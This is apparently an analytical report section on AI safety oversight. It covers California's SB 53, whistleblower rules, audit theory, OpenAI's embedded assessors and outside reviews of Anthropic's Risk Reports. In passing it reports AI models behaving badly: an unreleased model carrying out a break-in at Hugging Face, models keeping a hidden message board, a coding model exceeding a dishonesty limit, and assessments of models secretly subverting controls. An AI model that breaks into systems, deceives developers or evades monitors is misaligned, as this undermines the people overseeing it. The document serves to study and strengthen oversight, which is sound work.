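Suppose a tester wants to delay a release because an evaluation that her company's framework requires is unfinished. If the framework is voluntary, the chief executive can decide that beating a competitor is worth some embarrassment. If it is binding, the company's lawyers have to advise that the release would be illegal. A fine of $1 million might not stop the executive, but few people want a written record that they ignored that advice.

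The law also applies to all the large developers at once, which should reduce the fear of falling behind that led Anthropic to give up its promise to pause. But it requires each company to follow only its own framework, so a company with a demanding framework can still fall behind one that promised very little.

SB 53 makes it safer for some staff to object. Large developers must let employees who assess or manage risk report dangers anonymously, and must send whoever files a report monthly updates on the investigation. This fits what Adler and Borys call global transparency, because the employee learns what happened to her warning. The law also forbids companies from retaliating against her if she goes to the attorney general.

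Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify for the law's whistleblower protections. General labour law still gives some protection to other California employees who report a suspected violation of a statute. An ordinary engineer is therefore protected if she reports that her company broke its framework, but may not be if she reports a danger that breaks no rule. This problem is worse when a framework promises little, because engineers then have fewer violations to report.

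Supporters of SB 53 consider its lack of detail a strength. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer, Jon Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that policymakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions while the government collects evidence and checks their claims. Ball advised on *Trust but Verify* and has since joined OpenAI, and one of the paper's writers has moved to Anthropic, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Anthropic's provisional tests of autonomy were out of date within about a year, and a statute that named them would have been much harder to correct.

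Ball's argument is strongest for technical methods. Legislators don't need to understand biology evaluations to require that a company name the person who decides on a release, state which tests must come first, and report any model that breaks into someone else's computers. The EU code already gives instructions at roughly this level of detail. California has also done little of the checking that is supposed to balance its trust in companies, since its officials learned about the July break-in from OpenAI's disclosure.

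From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require more detailed frameworks than California's law does, and companies operating in both states may write one document that satisfies both laws. If those documents name specific safeguards and deadlines, that will suggest companies wrote vaguely in 2026 partly because California's law allowed it.

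## Review by outsiders and internal auditors

The usual remedy for box-ticking is to have someone else check the work. But reviewers can be careless too, like the independent adviser on the Nimrod, who signed without reading the reports. Even a careful reviewer may check the wrong thing.

A reviewer can ask whether the company completed the required steps, such as finishing its tests on time; whether the evidence supports the conclusion; and whether the rule itself is adequate, for instance whether it requires tests often enough. Judging the evidence requires understanding the tests, and only someone who did could have spotted the weak evaluations that Anthropic admitted to in 2024.

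### What auditors tend to check

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) how checking can become a ritual. Auditing had spread through Britain's hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors could seldom judge how well a doctor treated patients, so they checked whether the hospital had a system for managing quality. Organisations then produced the systems and records that auditors wanted to see. Power argued that the people who order such audits can feel reassured without learning much about the work. When an audit misses something serious, they often respond by ordering more audits.

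Power described two ways in which audits go wrong. Specialist staff may deal with the auditors and keep them away from everyone else, so nothing changes. Or professionals may change their work too much to fit what auditors can measure. An AI company could make the first mistake by hiring a compliance team to handle reviewers, and the second by favouring tests that give tidy scores. Power's book relies on examples, so it can't show how often audits fail in these ways.

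In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) examined several hundred corrective actions from dozens of workplace safety audit reports to see what each action would change. Most dealt with documents and the administration of the safety system, and few dealt directly with serious hazards. Correcting a document can be worthwhile, as the false reference to a fire suppression system in the Nimrod's documents shows. The study didn't measure whether the audits prevented accidents, but it suggests that a company can complete every action on an auditor's list and leave its main dangers unchanged.

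### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested AI models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't check these if they see only the finished model.

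On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

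| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, how well monitors work | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; the work on monitors is only a preliminary agreement |
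| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo's assignment is the clearest attempt to test a company's argument. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Apollo will assess four claims: that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting its controls, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Evidence could disprove any of these claims, so this check is much harder to pass than a review of whether OpenAI ran its tests.

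By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about how much of this work Apollo could do. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

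OpenAI's announcement supports Apollo's view of what the company had offered. Even for the first stage, the announcement listed selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and records of suspicious behaviour. If Meinke is right about the narrower scope, Apollo could say something about how OpenAI trained one model but very little about how models behave when staff use them. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought Apollo might not be able to reach any definitive finding.

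### Access to staff and systems

OpenAI said that, depending on what each assessment needed, its assessors could receive source code, training data and versions of models saved during training, and could talk to the researchers responsible. Transluce will see a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing, documents from OpenAI's safety cases and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can also read the models' unedited reasoning. These are much better sources than a finished model, and Transluce can run some of its own tests as well.

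But assessors have much less freedom than employees to learn things by asking staff or reading old conversations. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

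Von Arx says employees help reviewers find their blind spots, and the Hugging Face incident supports this. An assessor with a list of approved contacts might easily have missed the team that noticed the models' message board in May. An assessor who could search the company's messages would have had a better chance of finding that team. The rule about unapproved staff is also likely to discourage employees who have concerns that managers haven't heard.

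OpenAI has reasons to restrict access. Slack messages contain commercial secrets and private information about staff, and every additional person with access to an unreleased model is a security risk. The company told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It could address some of the criticism by letting assessors search only the Slack channels that deal with safety alerts.

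Transluce may ask for more access at any time. OpenAI decides, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, which helps protect against quiet refusals. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, so Altman's September promise remains unmet, although the assessors can see far more than most outsiders could before.

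### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI has loosened its publication rules since 2025. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the contract terms were themselves confidential. Apollo and Transluce can now explain their terms publicly. Under the older wording, Meinke might not have been free to complain about the scope of the assessment.

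OpenAI can still ask for redactions. Apollo says OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may then tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a sensible compromise, though readers may still lack important evidence.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Requiring confirmation guards against misunderstandings and careless remarks, but it also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm a true but embarrassing statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal.

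Transluce accepted a more serious restriction, which bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face. If Transluce had discovered that model's behaviour under these terms, it could not have published the finding, but would have given it to the Safety and Security Committee, which receives the unredacted version of Transluce's report. That could have led the company to act, but the public would have had to trust the committee.

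### Disputes and conflicts of interest

The same committee hears disputes about access or redactions. Transluce raises them with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the committee, and can go to the committee directly if that isn't enough.

The safety committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card* argues that the Foundation can't supervise the company independently, because nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. That conflict is real, but one of the other two directors, Zico Kolter, has chaired the committee since 2024, so the committee may be more independent than the board as a whole. An outside arbitrator would have been better still, particularly for disputes about what the public may read.

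Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI provides computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's rules for the programme also cover the disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods", which normally limit how soon someone can move between a reviewer and the company it reviews. These rules are important because the field is small and an assessor may hope for a job or another contract from the company.

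Goodfire is the least convincing as an independent reviewer. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks its assignment looks much like contract work. The refusal is some evidence of independence. Better tools for understanding models could also do more for safety than another report, but helping with OpenAI's research shouldn't count as a check on OpenAI.

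None of the pilots' four assignments is to review whether OpenAI has followed its Preparedness Framework. The terms Transluce describes give it no power to delay a training run or a release, and six weeks is too short to learn whether staff will still take alerts seriously a year later. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warned that such programmes may achieve little if the findings don't influence decisions. OpenAI could address this by requiring executives to answer the assessors in writing before approving a run.

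OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is an encouraging precedent. Before releasing these two models, which anyone could download and modify, OpenAI tried retraining them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and asked outsiders to criticise its methods. The review took several weeks, and OpenAI changed the final retraining process in response. It recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. This is the company's own account, but the review changed the evidence OpenAI had when it decided to release the models.

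### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

In its scaling policy, Anthropic says it aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its Risk Reports. Its plans for models that can automate top-level research include a review by at least one outsider who is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". A reviewer of a Risk Report can examine the whole argument, including how the company infers an overall level of risk from test results and safeguards, whereas OpenAI's assessors have narrower assignments.

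Anthropic's review rules refer to "highly capable" models, which the company defines using the automated-research threshold. This gives it considerable influence over when a review becomes necessary, because it decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and reworded the threshold twice in 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review, which is a useful safeguard against delay. A fixed date for reviews would be a stronger safeguard, because no one would first have to decide that a model was dangerous enough.

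Outsiders have reviewed parts of Anthropic's reasoning. In 2025, METR examined a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. It agreed that the risk was very low but criticised some of the arguments. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. Each review covered only one danger, so they are little help in judging Anthropic's other conclusions.

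Reviewers with both expertise and independence are hard to find. Holden Karnofsky, for example, developed the idea of scaling policies with METR before he joined Anthropic. METR's reviews can still be right, and it has published criticism, but a second reviewer with no such history would add confidence.

Karnofsky welcomed the move towards outside review when he defended the 2026 rewrite. But his worry about burdensome requirements applies here too, because preparing documents for a reviewer could easily take safety staff away from more important work. An honest reviewer may also find the evidence about a model as ambiguous as the company did, so the company still needs a rule for what to do when the evidence is unclear.

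### Internal auditors

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed a permanent check by internal auditors, who work for the company but report to the board instead of the executives. In the model he borrows from other industries, the people who build and run products manage the risks, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them, and auditors examine whether the whole arrangement works.

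Schuett thinks auditors could find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and receive reports from whistleblowers. They could also look where outsiders can't. At Anthropic, for instance, an auditor could have listed every platform on which Claude ran and checked that each had working classifiers. That would have been a good way to find the gap on the contractors' platforms.

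He also acknowledges that audits slow people down, that senior managers may gain control of the auditors, and that auditors have to be good enough to recognise a bad practice. The board can limit managers' control by hiring the chief auditor and setting the audit budget itself, but this won't help much if directors don't want to hear bad news.

### Reviews of compliance with a framework

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues, including Schuett, proposed a more direct check, in which an independent outsider would assess whether a company is following its own framework. The proposal covers who might conduct the review, what they could see, how they would judge compliance, what they would publish, when the review would happen and how its results would affect decisions. It offers a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option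 for each choice, so a company could start small.

According to the proposal, reviews cost money, create security risks and may damage a company's reputation. But they could also make staff follow the framework more carefully. A reviewer at xAI in August 2025 would have needed only a few minutes to see that the new coding model exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty. A reviewer at OpenAI in February 2026 would have had to interpret the disputed clause on misalignment, preferably before the model's release.

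Such a review is only as demanding as the framework. A company that promised only to consider a pause could easily get a clean report, the kind of comfort Power described. Reviewers should therefore also list the promises too vague to assess.

The schemes cover quite different questions.

| Scheme | Were the steps completed? | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | Is the rule adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
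| Apollo and METR at OpenAI | Not their main task | Yes, within the agreed scope | Only indirectly |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not its main task | Yes, for alignment tests | Partly, by judging whether the tests are good enough |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No | It may supply new evidence | No |
| Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Partly | Yes | Only if the reviewer goes beyond the report's argument |
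| Schuett's internal audit | Yes | Partly, depending on technical skill | Yes, for the company's own procedures |
| Third-party compliance review | Yes | Only where the framework requires good evidence | No |

These reviews are weakest at checking whether the rule itself is adequate. An internal auditor may tell the board that a threshold is too high, but the public probably won't hear about it. Even if OpenAI's assessors find that its models behave well and its monitors work, nobody may have asked whether the company should require more before it releases a model rated Critical.
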